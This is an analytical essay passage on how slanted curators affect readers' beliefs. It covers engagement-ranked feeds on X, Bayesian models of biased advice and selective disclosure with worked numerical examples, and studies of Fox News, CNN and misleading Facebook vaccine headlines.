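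A model that learns from reactions will favour a side whose posts get reactions from more people. Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025), in *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, examined who retweeted about 1.3 million posts by members of Congress from 2009 to 2019. Democrats' posts were retweeted almost entirely by liberals, while Republicans' posts were retweeted by people across the spectrum, including many liberals. A maximizer trained on this record would predict that a Republican's post will do reasonably well with almost anyone. Some of those liberals may have retweeted a post to attack it, but the maximizer would count those retweets like any others. Chang and colleagues did not study ranking, so nobody knows how much of the lean this explains.

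The supply of posts matters too. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses the paired timelines that Milli and colleagues collected in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts appeared in Democrats' ranked feeds about twice as often as the accounts those Democrats followed would predict. But tweets that stirred up conflict made up 30 per cent of the average right-leaning account's tweets in the sample, against 22 per cent for left-leaning accounts and 12 per cent for neutral ones. With controls for such tweets, verification badge type and attention from Musk, right-leaning accounts gained no more exposure than neutral ones.

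On this reading, the algorithm gave more exposure to tweets that stirred up conflict, and right-leaning accounts posted more of them. This can't be the full explanation, because left-leaning accounts still lost exposure relative to neutral ones after the same adjustments. The method is also correlational, and it relied on a language model to judge which tweets stirred up conflict.

The owner's influence is harder to determine. In the same data, Musk's account reached 94 of 376 participants through the chronological feed and 179 through the ranked one. Accounts that he had replied to or retweeted gained more exposure than others, and 99 of these were right-leaning, compared with about 48 expected if he had chosen accounts regardless of politics. This could mean that engineers had given him special treatment, or only that attention from the most prominent person on a network greatly increases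 an account's exposure.

An owner's commercial decisions can also produce a political lean. Efstratiou and colleagues found that accounts that often posted external links lost exposure, perhaps because links take people away from the platform. The Associated Press, the New York Times, the BBC and Reuters were among the accounts that lost the most. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, ranking cut posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets by more than half. But liberal outlets had supplied 8.5 per cent of the posts in participants' chronological feeds and conservative outlets only 3.2 per cent, so an equal proportional cut removed much more liberal news. A rule against links could therefore move a feed to the right even if nobody intended a political effect.

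Comparing the two feeds for one person shows that her choice of accounts cannot explain the whole lean. The comparison can't separate the three causes, because they feed into each other: people react to what others post, and others post what the owner's weights reward. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) got further on a related question in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, by comparing what real users watched with what bots watched when they followed the recommendations those users would have received. According to Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People*, the bots saw less partisan content on average, so the users' own tastes accounted for the difference. This method separates a user's taste from the recommendations, but the recommendations still combine other people's reactions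 with the company's decisions.

Someone inside a platform could go further, for example by ranking the same posts under different weights or by retraining the model on a sample with equal numbers of reactions from each side. Outsiders lack the trained model and live data needed to do this.

### A slant that varies from reader to reader

The lean differs between users. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,120 accounts run on X in November 2024. The language model GPT-4o chose what each account followed and liked, based on one of 14 invented personas with fixed politics. Right-leaning posts appeared 23.3 per cent more often in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and the increase was nearly the same for left-leaning and right-leaning personas. The frequency of left-leaning posts did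 not change significantly for left-leaning personas but fell by 17 per cent for right-leaning ones. Toxic posts appeared 80 per cent more often for left-leaning personas, with no increase for the others.

The researchers also varied the age, gender or location that X could see or infer while keeping the persona's behaviour the same. These details had no consistent effect on average. They seemed to matter for particular personas, since 26 of 252 comparisons were statistically significant and chance would produce about 13. New accounts run by a language model may not get the same feeds as established human users, so the exact figures are less reliable than the finding that the feeds differ.

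By contrast, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), which used real people's timelines, reported that ranking amplified tweets from far-left friends by about 22 per cent for far-left participants.

This makes a maximizer's slant harder to correct for than an identifiable editorial line. A user of X would need to know the direction and size of the lean in her own feed. In the 2023 experiment, ranking raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent for Democrats, but only from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent for Republicans and Independents. She could compare her algorithmic feed with her chronological one, but if she has followed accounts that the algorithm suggested, the chronological feed will have shifted too, and the comparison will understate the lean.

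Musk's endorsement of Trump in July 2024 gave X something closer to an identifiable political line. Users who know about the endorsement may be more wary, but it doesn't help them recognize a lean that comes from a rule on links or from other people's replies.

### One platform in 2023

Gauthier and colleagues warn that their results are specific to one platform at one time and depend on its owner's preferences. The feed has changed since then. X was never a pure engagement maximizer, so some of the political lean may come from rules unrelated to predicted reactions.

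The rightward lean on Twitter and X is fairly well established for 2020 to 2024, because it appears in company data, volunteers' timelines, a randomised experiment and automated accounts. Evidence from before 2020 is weaker. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021) released 15 bots on Twitter in 2019 that behaved at random and differed only in the first news source they followed. The researchers found no strong or consistent bias in the news feed itself. What the bots saw depended heavily on that first source, and almost 15 per cent of the links shown to bots that started with the right-wing site Breitbart came from low-credibility sites.

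Other platforms may lean the other way or not at all. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues used artificial accounts with political leanings from far left to far right and found that YouTube's recommendations leaned left even for accounts with no viewing history (*YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, 2023). Researchers writing for the think tank Brookings studied real users and found that YouTube pulled them slightly to the right.

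The evidence from X is therefore a poor guide to which way another engagement maximizer will lean, and some may be balanced. But their users would have no easy way to tell. Researchers who have tried to measure YouTube's lean disagree about its direction, so an ordinary viewer has little chance of knowing which way to correct for it.

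## When does a slanted but accurate source inform, and when does it mislead?

A reader who knows which way a curator leans can correct for the lean, and in some situations she learns more from that curator than from a neutral one that is right about as often. The political scientist Randall Calvert made this argument in 1985 about politicians choosing advisers. Other models show that a curator can lead readers to a firm false belief even when it passes on only accurate reports. The two results rest on different assumptions about what the reader knows.

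### The value of a warning from an ally

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, considered a decision maker who wants the best outcome and relies on advice that takes effort to obtain and is sometimes wrong. Cognitive theories had assumed that people prefer advice from their own side, a habit known as selective exposure. Calvert showed that under certain reasonable circumstances a rational person would do the same, even if biased advice is no easier to obtain than neutral advice and has no value in itself. The reason, according to Myers (1998) in *When biased advice is a good thing*, is that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts the decision maker to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

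In an example with invented numbers, a reader follows a long series of plans to contract out public services and correctly believes that nine in ten of them are good. A neutral curator judges each plan and is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. The free-market assistant endorses 98 per cent of the good plans and 40 per cent of the bad ones.

Out of 1,000 plans, 900 are good and 100 are bad. The neutral curator warns against 180 of the good plans and 80 of the bad ones. A plan she warns against therefore still has a 180 ÷ 260, or 0.69, probability of being good, so the reader should support it anyway. The neutral curator's warnings never change the reader's decision, and the reader is right about 900 plans, the same number as if she had read nothing.

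The free-market assistant warns against only 18 of the good plans and 60 of the bad ones. After one of its warnings, the probability that the plan is good falls to 18 ÷ 78, or 0.23, and she should oppose it. If she always follows its advice, she is right about 882 good plans and 60 bad ones, or 94.2 per cent of all the plans.

On an even mix of good and bad plans, the assistant would be right 79 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the neutral curator. Its warnings are valuable because it rarely warns against a good plan, but its endorsements raise the probability that a plan is good only from 0.9 to 0.96. Similarly, Alex Tabarrok conceded that a private contractor may have caused the November air traffic failure. Readers who know that he favours privatisation have more reason to believe him than if a critic of privatisation had written the same sentence.

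The advantage disappears if the reader doesn't know about the slant. If she mistakes the assistant for a neutral curator, she will give its warning the wrong weight, even though the warning is informative. She will take it to mean a probability of 0.69, support the plan anyway, and be right 90 per cent of the time.

It also disappears if she starts from the opposite opinion. When only one plan in ten is good and she knows it, the assistant endorses 98 good plans and 360 bad ones out of every 1,000. Its endorsement raises the probability that a plan is good from 0.1 to only 0.21, so she still opposes every plan. A curator slanted the other way, which endorses 60 per cent of good plans and only 2 per cent of bad ones, would help her. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions for readers whose starting beliefs are accurate.

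| Probability that a plan is good | No advice | Neutral curator | Slanted in favour | Slanted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 94.2 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 80 | 79 | 79 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 90 | 94.2 | 90 |

An undecided reader should choose the neutral curator, though the difference is small. People with strong opinions have good reason to listen to their own side, provided it sometimes disagrees with them.

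Suppose the reader's strong opinion is wrong, and only one plan in ten is good when she believes nine in ten are. She dismisses the neutral curator's warnings, supports every plan, and is right 10 per cent of the time. With the assistant she is right 64 per cent of the time, because she takes its warnings seriously. She would be right 80 per cent of the time if she trusted the neutral curator, but someone with her opinions would not.

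In these figures, both kinds of mistake count equally. If approving a bad plan does more than about eight times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the neutral curator is the better choice even for the reader at 0.9, because it endorses only 20 of the 100 bad plans, while the assistant endorses 40.

*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) extends Calvert's model to an adviser who may also want a particular decision and choose its message accordingly. A project is worth a fixed amount to the policymaker plus an amount that only the adviser can see. The adviser has its own fixed amount, and recommends the project whenever that amount plus the one only it can see is above zero.

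Suppose the policymaker's fixed amount is 4 and the unknown part can be anything from −10 to 10. Letterie and Swank's formula then gives her an average payoff of 4 with no adviser, 4.5 with an adviser whose own amount is zero, and 4.9 with one that shares her 4. A more enthusiastic adviser, at 8, brings the payoff back down to 4.5. An adviser below −2 is useless because it would object to so many worthwhile projects that she would ignore its objections. The best adviser here shares her aims, and the model measures success by those aims, not by how accurate her beliefs are.

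*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a close ally, a better-informed expert with a stronger bias, or both. The expert reports truthfully only if its bias is below a threshold, and honesty is harder to sustain when the leader consults both. As the expert's bias grows, the leader first drops the ally to keep the expert honest, then replaces the expert with the ally.

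The advisers in that model can lie without penalty. A truth-tracking curator seldom passes on a falsehood, so it would have to mislead mostly by leaving things out. Economists have studied this kind of omission separately, and their conclusions were at first surprisingly optimistic.

### When silence gives the curator away

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can report or conceal each one but not misreport it, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. Milgrom showed that if reporting costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer should adopt "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything withheld is very unfavourable. The salesman can then do no better than disclose everything.

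Suppose an inspector gives a newly privatised control tower a safety rating from 1 to 10, with every rating equally likely, and the free-market assistant can either show the rating or leave it out. If readers took silence to mean an average rating of 5.5, the assistant would gain by showing any rating of 6 or more. Silence would then mean a rating between 1 and 5, or 3 on average, so the assistant would also gain by showing a 4 or a 5. Silence would now mean 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so it would gain by showing a 3. By the same reasoning it would show a 2, and readers would know that silence means a 1.

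*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that competition between interested parties may not be needed to bring out the facts, contrary to the usual view. It may be unnecessary if the decision maker reasons strategically and knows both which facts matter and what the interested party wants. For someone who lacks this knowledge or skill, competition is generally not enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In that case, it can reduce or even eliminate the need for prior knowledge and strategic thinking. If every important fact helps one side or the other, somebody has a reason to report it. A reader who saw both the National Review editorial and Holly Baxter's column would have learned about the contractor without suspecting anyone of hiding it.

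These results depend on conditions that news often doesn't meet. The most demanding is that the reader knows there is something to disclose, as she does in the example, where she knows that the inspector issued a rating. Someone who has never heard that a contractor made the faulty update cannot notice that a summary leaves this out, and a television viewer who doesn't know about a story cannot infer anything from her channel's failure to mention it.

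The argument fails if readers can't tell whether the assistant has a rating to hide. Suppose that the inspector visits only half of all towers and readers don't know which ones. Silence may now mean only that a tower wasn't inspected. By the same reasoning as before, the assistant hides every rating from 1 to 4, and a fully rational reader treats silence as a rating of about 4.6. She is right on average, but when the hidden rating is a 1, she thinks the tower is far safer than it is. *Verifiability and effective persuasion* (2023), a study of expert advice, cites Shin's general result from 1994 that when an expert is imperfectly informed, telling the whole truth is never part of an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing strategy.

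Disclosing an item also has a drawback for a curator, because a summary has room for only a few items and each one displaces another. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when disclosing evidence has a drawback for the source, each source may disclose less because others are disclosing too, and adding a competing source can leave the reader worse off.

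Finally, she must know which way the source leans. If the assistant might be either for or against privatisation, a missing rating could be a 2 that an advocate hid or a 9 that an opponent hid. A missing rating is even less informative when the curator is an engagement maximizer, which would leave out a dull 9 and a dull 2 alike. Scepticism works best when the reader can identify the curator's bias. It also requires her to ask what is missing, which real readers may not do.

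### How accurate reports can produce a false belief

In December 1953 the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to fight the evidence on smoking and cancer with their own science. The committee they set up in 1954 funded research and publicised independent studies that suited the industry. One pamphlet went to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway called this the "tobacco strategy".

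It is hard to tell from history alone how much the strategy mattered, because smoking was popular and the industry had political influence. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) therefore simulated it in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*. Their propagandist is an extreme case of the slanted but accurate curator, because in the main version of the model it only passes on other people's real findings.

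The simulated scientists choose between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that works slightly more often. They know only that the new one is either slightly better or slightly worse, and each starts with a random degree of confidence that it is better. In every round, those who favour the new treatment try it a set number of times, while the others use the old one and produce no new evidence. All of them then update their confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

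Policymakers do no experiments, and each listens to some of the scientists. They start out sceptical, believing the probability that the new treatment is better is below one half. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and sends every policymaker only those in which the new treatment did badly. Nobody commits fraud or hides a study from the other scientists.

In many of the simulations, the scientists became more than 99 per cent sure of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Without the propagandist, policymakers lagged only slightly behind the scientists. Weatherall and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and left out the runs, at most 10 per cent of the total, in which the scientists settled on the wrong answer.

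They describe the process as a tug of war, and the model's rules let us calculate who wins. Suppose 20 scientists each try the new treatment ten times a round, and it really works 55 per cent of the time. About 26 per cent of their results will show fewer than five successes by chance. Hearing one scientist's full results multiplies a policymaker's odds on the truth by about 1.2 in a typical round, while the propagandist, drawing on all 20 scientists, divides them by about 24. The effects of hearing from several scientists multiply, so the policymaker needs to hear directly from at least 16 of the 20 before her odds on the truth rise on average.

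Part of the propagandist's advantage comes from repetition. In the main version of the model, a policymaker who hears about the same unlucky result from both the scientist and the propagandist counts it twice. When Weatherall and colleagues reran the simulations without double counting, the results were similar in kind, but the propagandist was weaker, especially against policymakers who listened to many scientists. In the example above, nine scientists would be enough without double counting, instead of 16.

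Larger studies weaken the propagandist. With 100 trials per study instead of ten, about 13 per cent of results point the wrong way, and with 1,000 trials fewer than one in a thousand do, which leaves the propagandist almost nothing to pass on. A bigger difference between the treatments has the same effect. Adding scientists does not necessarily help. If a policymaker still listens to the same few, the extra scientists mostly produce more misleading results for the propagandist to use. A long scientific debate also gives the propagandist more time to mislead the policymaker whenever its influence outweighs that of the scientists.

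Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run its own studies and publish only the ones that supported its position. This worked too, particularly when it divided its budget into many tiny studies. But passing on other people's findings is cheaper and harder to detect, and it was often more effective when the scientific community was large and the question difficult.

Even-handed reporting did not solve the problem. In another version, policymakers got all their information from a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round, much as the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to balance controversial topics from 1949 to 1987. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random, and never faster. Weatherall and colleagues also tried a journalist who reported only surprising results,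 the closest their work comes to an engagement maximizer. In some settings the policymakers accepted the wrong theory, but the outcome depended so heavily on the size of the studies that the researchers judged it ambiguous.

### What the reader needs to know

The policymakers in these simulations treat whatever reaches them as a fair sample of the evidence, which Milgrom's buyer would never do. A simpler case shows how much this assumption matters.

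Suppose 100 independent studies address the same yes-or-no question, each with a 60 per cent chance of getting the right answer, and 60 of them do. A curator shares only the 40 that got it wrong, and describes each accurately. Each study should multiply the odds on the answer it supports by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. A trusting reader who starts with even odds and sees only those 40 studies reaches odds of 1.5 to the power 40, or about 11 million to 1, in favour of the wrong answer.

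Another reader sees the same studies but knows that the curator shares only studies on that side and that there were 100 in all. She can infer that the other 60 pointed the opposite way. The 40 she saw cancel out 40 of those, and the remaining 20 give odds of 1.5 to the power 20, or about 3,300 to 1, in favour of the truth.

| What the reader assumes | Resulting odds |
|---|---|
| The 40 studies are a fair sample | 11 million to 1 for the falsehood |
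| The curator hides the other side, and there were 60 studies | 3,300 to 1 for the falsehood |
| The curator hides the other side, and there were 80 studies | Even |
| The curator hides the other side, and there were 60 or 100 studies, equally likely | 1.3 to 1 for the truth |
| The curator hides the other side, and there were 100 studies | 3,300 to 1 for the truth |

In this case, a reader therefore needs to know the total as well as the curator's slant. Knowing only the slant protects her from false certainty, but her beliefs should end up close to where they started. If she guesses too low a total, she will still believe the falsehood.

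The truth-tracking ratio does not reveal the problem, because this curator never shows an inaccurate report. If it shared all 40 misleading studies and six of the others, the trusting reader would still reach odds of nearly a million to 1 in favor of the falsehood. She would favor the truth only if the curator shared more than 40 of the other 60.

A trusting reader can tolerate more slant when the evidence is more lopsided. If the evidence splits 60–40 against the curator's side, the curator can be up to one and a half times as likely to show a study that helps its side as one that hurts it before the reader starts to favor the wrong answer. If the split is 90–10, it can be up to nine times as likely. The free-market assistant's sevenfold preference for truths that help its side would therefore leave the reader with the right answer on a 90–10 question but badly mislead them on a 60–40 one.

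Readers' uncertainty about hidden studies can hurt the curator too. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who publicly commits to one experiment, then can privately run more and disclose only the results it likes. If the sender would gain from selective disclosure, and the audience is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the sender could run, the sender does worse than if it could bind itself in advance. A slanted curator with a good case therefore has a reason to tell readers how many studies it looked at, though one with a bad case would rather keep the number vague.

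All these figures assume the studies are independent. If the 40 studies share a flaw or reuse the same data, they should count for much less, and both readers will be too confident.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Researchers who measure misinformation by counting links to unreliable websites miss this kind of damage. *False memories to fake news* (2026) criticises the practice for this reason, and notes that professional propagandists use claims that are neither wholly true nor wholly false. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand made a rare attempt to compare the effects of false stories and misleading true ones in a 2024 paper in *Science*.

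MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes research based on the idea that a story's total effect is its persuasive power multiplied by the number of people who see it. To estimate persuasive power, the researchers showed thousands of survey participants the headlines of 130 vaccine stories and measured how much each one changed people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. A separate group rated the headlines. The reliable predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms people's health. The researchers then used ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that Americans viewed widely on Facebook in the first three months of 2021.

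CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that false claims about the vaccine lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged did more harm per view than unflagged ones, but they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3 per cent. As a result, flagged stories lowered intention by an estimated 0.05 points per user, while unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered it by an estimated 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

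The most viewed story, from the Chicago Tribune, reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID vaccination and that federal health officials were investigating. The headline received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who scroll past a headline never open the article.

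The headline left out how many vaccinated people had not died, which is the equivalent of the 100 studies. Among many millions of people, some will die within two weeks of any event by coincidence, so a reader can learn little about the vaccine from a single death without knowing how many deaths to expect. *Reexamining Misinformation* (Penn Engineering, 2024) reports another example from Allen, in which the most popular Facebook story before the 2020 election was about military ballots found in the trash, mostly votes for Trump. The story was true, but the headline did not mention that there were only nine ballots.

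The estimates are indirect. Participants reported their intentions right after reading a headline in a survey, and the researchers assumed that the effect carries over to a glance at a feed. Allen calls her figure of about 3 million people who might otherwise have got vaccinated a "back-of-the-envelope estimate". The study also measured intentions, not beliefs, so it cannot show how many people came to think the vaccine was more dangerous than it is.

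The 46-fold gap also depends on Facebook's rules. Its fact-checking filter probably helps explain why so few people saw flagged stories, so the gap could be much smaller on a platform without one. The estimate leaves out falsehoods in posts without links.

The Tribune wasn't campaigning against vaccines, and Facebook's feed had no position on them. The study is good evidence that true but incomplete stories can do more damage in total than false ones, and it shows that a feed ranked largely by engagement can spread them without taking a side. A curator with an openly pro-vaccine line might have left out the doctor's death, or shown it next to the number of people vaccinated safely. Its readers would probably have judged the risk more accurately that winter, but they would have had to rely on the same curator to report any real side effect.

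## What has partisan news done to its audience's beliefs?

Partisan news outlets are curators with an identifiable slant, and social scientists have studied them for much longer than feeds or AI assistants. Most of these outlets mix accurate reports with false ones, so it is hard to tell whether slant or inaccuracy harms their audiences' beliefs. In early 2020, two American television hosts with the same slant took opposite positions on an urgent question of fact. Comparing their audiences can partly separate the effect of inaccuracy from the effect of slant.

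### Two hosts with the same slant

In *Opinions as Facts*, Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2022) used software to compare the 2019 transcripts of prime-time programmes on Fox News, a conservative network, and MSNBC, its liberal rival. Fox broadcast *Tucker Carlson Tonight* and *Hannity* back to back, and they were then the most watched programmes on American cable news, with about 4 million viewers each. *Hannity* was more similar to Carlson's programme than to almost any other, both in its topics and in how it covered them.

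The two then diverged over COVID-19. Carlson devoted much of his programme to the virus on 28 January, more than a month before the first reported American death, and returned to it throughout February. Sean Hannity barely mentioned it until the end of that month, then played it down and accused Democrats of using it as a political weapon. By mid-March, after President Trump had declared a national emergency, both hosts were treating it as serious. To check this, the researchers had five online workers read each script that mentioned the virus and judge whether it warned of many deaths or serious illnesses in the United States. Carlson's scripts did so most often for nearly the whole period, and Hannity's least often.

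Carlson and Hannity both took positions that suited a conservative host, with Carlson blaming China for a lack of openness and Hannity blaming the Democrats. Their shared slant therefore did not determine whether viewers heard an accurate warning.

On 3 April 2020 the researchers surveyed Republicans aged 55 or older, including 1,045 who watched Fox News at least once a week. They asked when each person had first changed any habit because of the virus, such as washing hands more often or avoiding large events. Hannity's viewers first changed a habit about four days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's about three days earlier, after adjustment for demographics and the other programmes they watched. Carlson's viewers were 11.7 percentage points more likely than viewers of other Fox shows to have changed something before 1 March, and Hannity's were 11.2 points less likely.

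Such a survey cannot show that the programmes caused the difference. People who did not want to believe in the danger may have preferred Hannity, and some may have misremembered the date. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore examined cases and deaths in each county, and looked for an instrumental variable, something that pushes people towards one programme without affecting their health in any other way. They multiplied the share of households with a television on during Hannity's hour, leaving out those watching Fox, by Fox's share of the local audience at other times in the evening.

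Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of households in one county have a television on during Hannity's hour, and 40 per cent in another. If Fox usually gets a tenth of the audience in both places, habit alone would give Hannity 6 per cent of households in the first county and 4 per cent in the second. If Fox gets only a fiftieth, the figures are 1.2 and 0.8 per cent, so the same difference in habits produces a gap only a fifth as large. The researchers adjust separately for viewing habits and for Fox's popularity, so a county cannot score highly just because its residents like Fox or stay at home in the evening. Some of the variation comes from time zones, since a programme that starts at nine in New York starts at six in Los Angeles, but the strictest version of the analysis compares only counties within the same state.

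By this method, an increase of one standard deviation in Hannity's audience relative to Carlson's led to 26 per cent more deaths by 28 March, 38 per cent more by 4 April and 33 per cent more by 11 April. The last figure is the least certain. A comparison with the same adjustments but no instrument gives much smaller gaps of 4 per cent on 28 March and 9 per cent on 11 April, which the researchers regard as a plausible lower bound. They suggest that the instrument gives larger figures partly because ratings measure audiences imprecisely, and partly because it puts more weight on counties where more people fell ill and died. The national death toll was still in the low thousands in late March, so the percentages for that period represent small numbers of deaths.

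The timing of the effects is the best reason to think that the broadcasts were responsible. The hosts differed most in mid-February, and their viewers' behaviour differed most about two weeks later. The gap in cases peaked in mid-March and then shrank, and the gap in deaths followed about two weeks after the peak in cases. A permanent difference between the audiences, such as distrust of science, would not have produced a gap that grew and shrank as the broadcasts changed.

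The case is strong evidence that accuracy matters even when slant stays the same, but weaker evidence that Carlson was a truth-tracking curator. For much of February even Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, was suggesting that the United States would probably contain the virus, so Carlson was right when most experts were not. A host who was always ready to warn about threats from China would also have been right this time, for reasons that had little to do with the evidence, and Nozick wanted to distinguish such lucky guesses from knowledge.

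Carlson's record on other questions was poor. His programme later hosted a Chinese virologist who falsely alleged that the Chinese Communist Party had created the virus as a bioweapon. In September 2020 he called climate change a "liberal invention". After the presidential election that November, Fox's opinion hosts kept questioning the result while its news anchors reported that Joe Biden had won. Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 13,744 people around that time. Regular viewers of Fox's opinion programmes were 17 percentage points more likely than other Fox viewers to believe that Trump had received more votes, and 19 points more likely to believe that voting machines had switched votes. The survey doesn't show that the programmes caused these beliefs, because people who already doubted the result may have chosen to watch them.

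A curator can therefore track the truth on one subject and not on another. A reader who trusted Carlson more in April because he had been right in February would have been badly served by November.

### A month of CNN

Television viewers seldom get such a clean comparison. More often, each network covers the stories that suit its side and neglects the rest. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla call this "partisan coverage filtering". A whole network omits certain facts for months, so its viewers never learn them. This differs from agenda setting, which makes a topic seem important, and from framing, which shapes how people see it.

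Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, tested what happens when viewers of one network watch another network's selection of news. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and very little CNN or MSNBC, and recruited 763 people. The participants were 54 years old on average, 92 per cent were Republicans, and they reported watching about 14 hours of Fox a week. All had said they were willing to watch CNN for money. The researchers picked 304 at random and paid them $15 an hour to watch it in prime time from 31 August to 25 September 2020. The others were not paid to watch CNN and mostly kept their usual viewing habits.

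To be paid, participants had to answer questions about what CNN had shown. They got an average of 12.4 out of 15 right, according to the researchers' own account in Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*. Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that they watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week.

The researchers also counted the words each network spent on particular subjects that month. *Over 700 Fox News viewers were paid to watch CNN* (Taylor, 2022) gives some of the results, and Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, gives exact counts for COVID-19.

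| Subject, September 2020 | Words on CNN | Words on Fox News |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's failures to protect people from COVID-19 | 21,244 | 2,086 |
| How severe COVID-19 was | 10,251 | 709 |
| Harm from "extreme racial ideologies" and protests | 1,712 | 15,003 |
| Democrats' support for those ideologies and protests | about 1,300 | over 15,000 |

CNN also filtered the news. In an interview quoted in CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), Kalla pointed out that Fox gave about fifteen times as much coverage as CNN to the Abraham Accords, the agreements that normalised relations between Israel and some Arab states. The accords were among Trump's main diplomatic achievements. A viewer of either network could have had an accurate picture of what it covered and still known little about what the other side would have called the main story of the month.

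Three days after the payments stopped, the people who had watched CNN were 5 percentage points more likely than the other group to believe that some people suffer from long COVID. They were less likely to believe the false claims that Biden wanted to eliminate all police funding and that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots. They were also 10 points less likely to think that Biden's supporters were happy when police officers got shot.

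Other changes were in predictions and priorities, which are harder to score as true or false. The CNN group was 13 points less likely to agree that many more police would get shot by Black Lives Matter activists if Biden won, and 11 points less likely to want the president to focus on violent protesters rather than the virus. They also became more supportive of voting by mail.

Deeper attitudes hardly changed. According to CJR, party identification and views on race, climate change and policing stayed the same. The group rated Trump about 3 points lower on a 100-point scale but did not trust Biden more, and the researchers found no effect on how people voted. This fits the idea of filtering, since new information changed people's beliefs about what had happened much more than which side they were on.

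The viewers' belief that Fox would discuss something bad Trump had done also fell by 0.20 standard deviations, although they did not think any better of CNN. They noticed what Fox left out after watching CNN. This gives some support to Milgrom and Roberts's view that competition between opposed sources can bring hidden facts to light, but only for people who watch both, and few did so without payment.

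By late November, the effects had largely disappeared. Most of the group had gone back to Fox and, as Lempinen reports, to their former opinions. Broockman and Kalla think regular viewing "replenishes" partisan beliefs. On X, by contrast, turning off the ranked feed did not reverse its effects, probably because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. In both cases, people's beliefs seem to have depended on what they continued to see.

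The experiment was limited to people willing to watch another network for money. The researchers did not tell them to give up Fox, and some may have recorded it to watch later. The experiment also tested only Fox viewers watching CNN, because Trump was president and the researchers expected Fox to hide more about the party in power. They would have paid CNN viewers to watch Fox if a Democrat had been president, and they did not assume that either network was more objective.

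The study's most important limit here is that it measures how far apart two slanted sources move their audiences' beliefs, so it cannot show how much damage either does compared with a balanced source or an engagement-ranked feed. It also cannot separate the effects of omission from those of falsehood, because Fox was airing suggestions of postal voting fraud as well as leaving things out.

The audience of a strongly slanted outlet does not always hold many false beliefs. In a 2021 survey described by CJR, the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organisation, asked people about eight false statements on COVID-19. Among people who trusted Fox, 36 per cent believed, or were unsure about, at least four of them. Among people who trusted MSNBC, which leans left about as openly as Fox leans right, at least a third believed none. The survey did not cover what either network had broadcast,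 and people inclined to believe the statements may have been drawn to Fox. Pandemic misinformation also mostly appealed to the right, so a survey on a subject where the left had more at stake might have given a different result.

### Votes, home pages and trust

Economists first measured Fox News's effect on votes because votes are easier to count than beliefs. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared towns with and without the channel, which cable companies added town by town after its launch in October 1996. By the 2000 election, it was available in about a fifth of the 9,256 towns they studied. After they controlled for differences between towns, Fox's availability seemed largely accidental. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox than in towns without it.

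They turned this into a persuasion rate, roughly the share of viewers who were not already going to vote Republican but did so because of the channel. The rate was between 3 and 28 per cent, depending on how they measured the audience. Later estimates are often higher. Bursztyn and colleagues cite work by Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) that estimated Fox's persuasion rate at 58 per cent in 2000, 27 per cent in 2004 and 28 per cent in 2008. Their own estimate is 24 per cent for Hannity's programme relative to Carlson's, based on whether people had changed their habits by 1 March 2020.

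A persuasion rate, like the shift in opinion on X, does not show whether the new views were based on anything false. The vote studies establish that a slanted curator can have lasting political influence. The month of CNN viewing gives a better idea of the beliefs that might lie behind that influence, though it did not change any votes.

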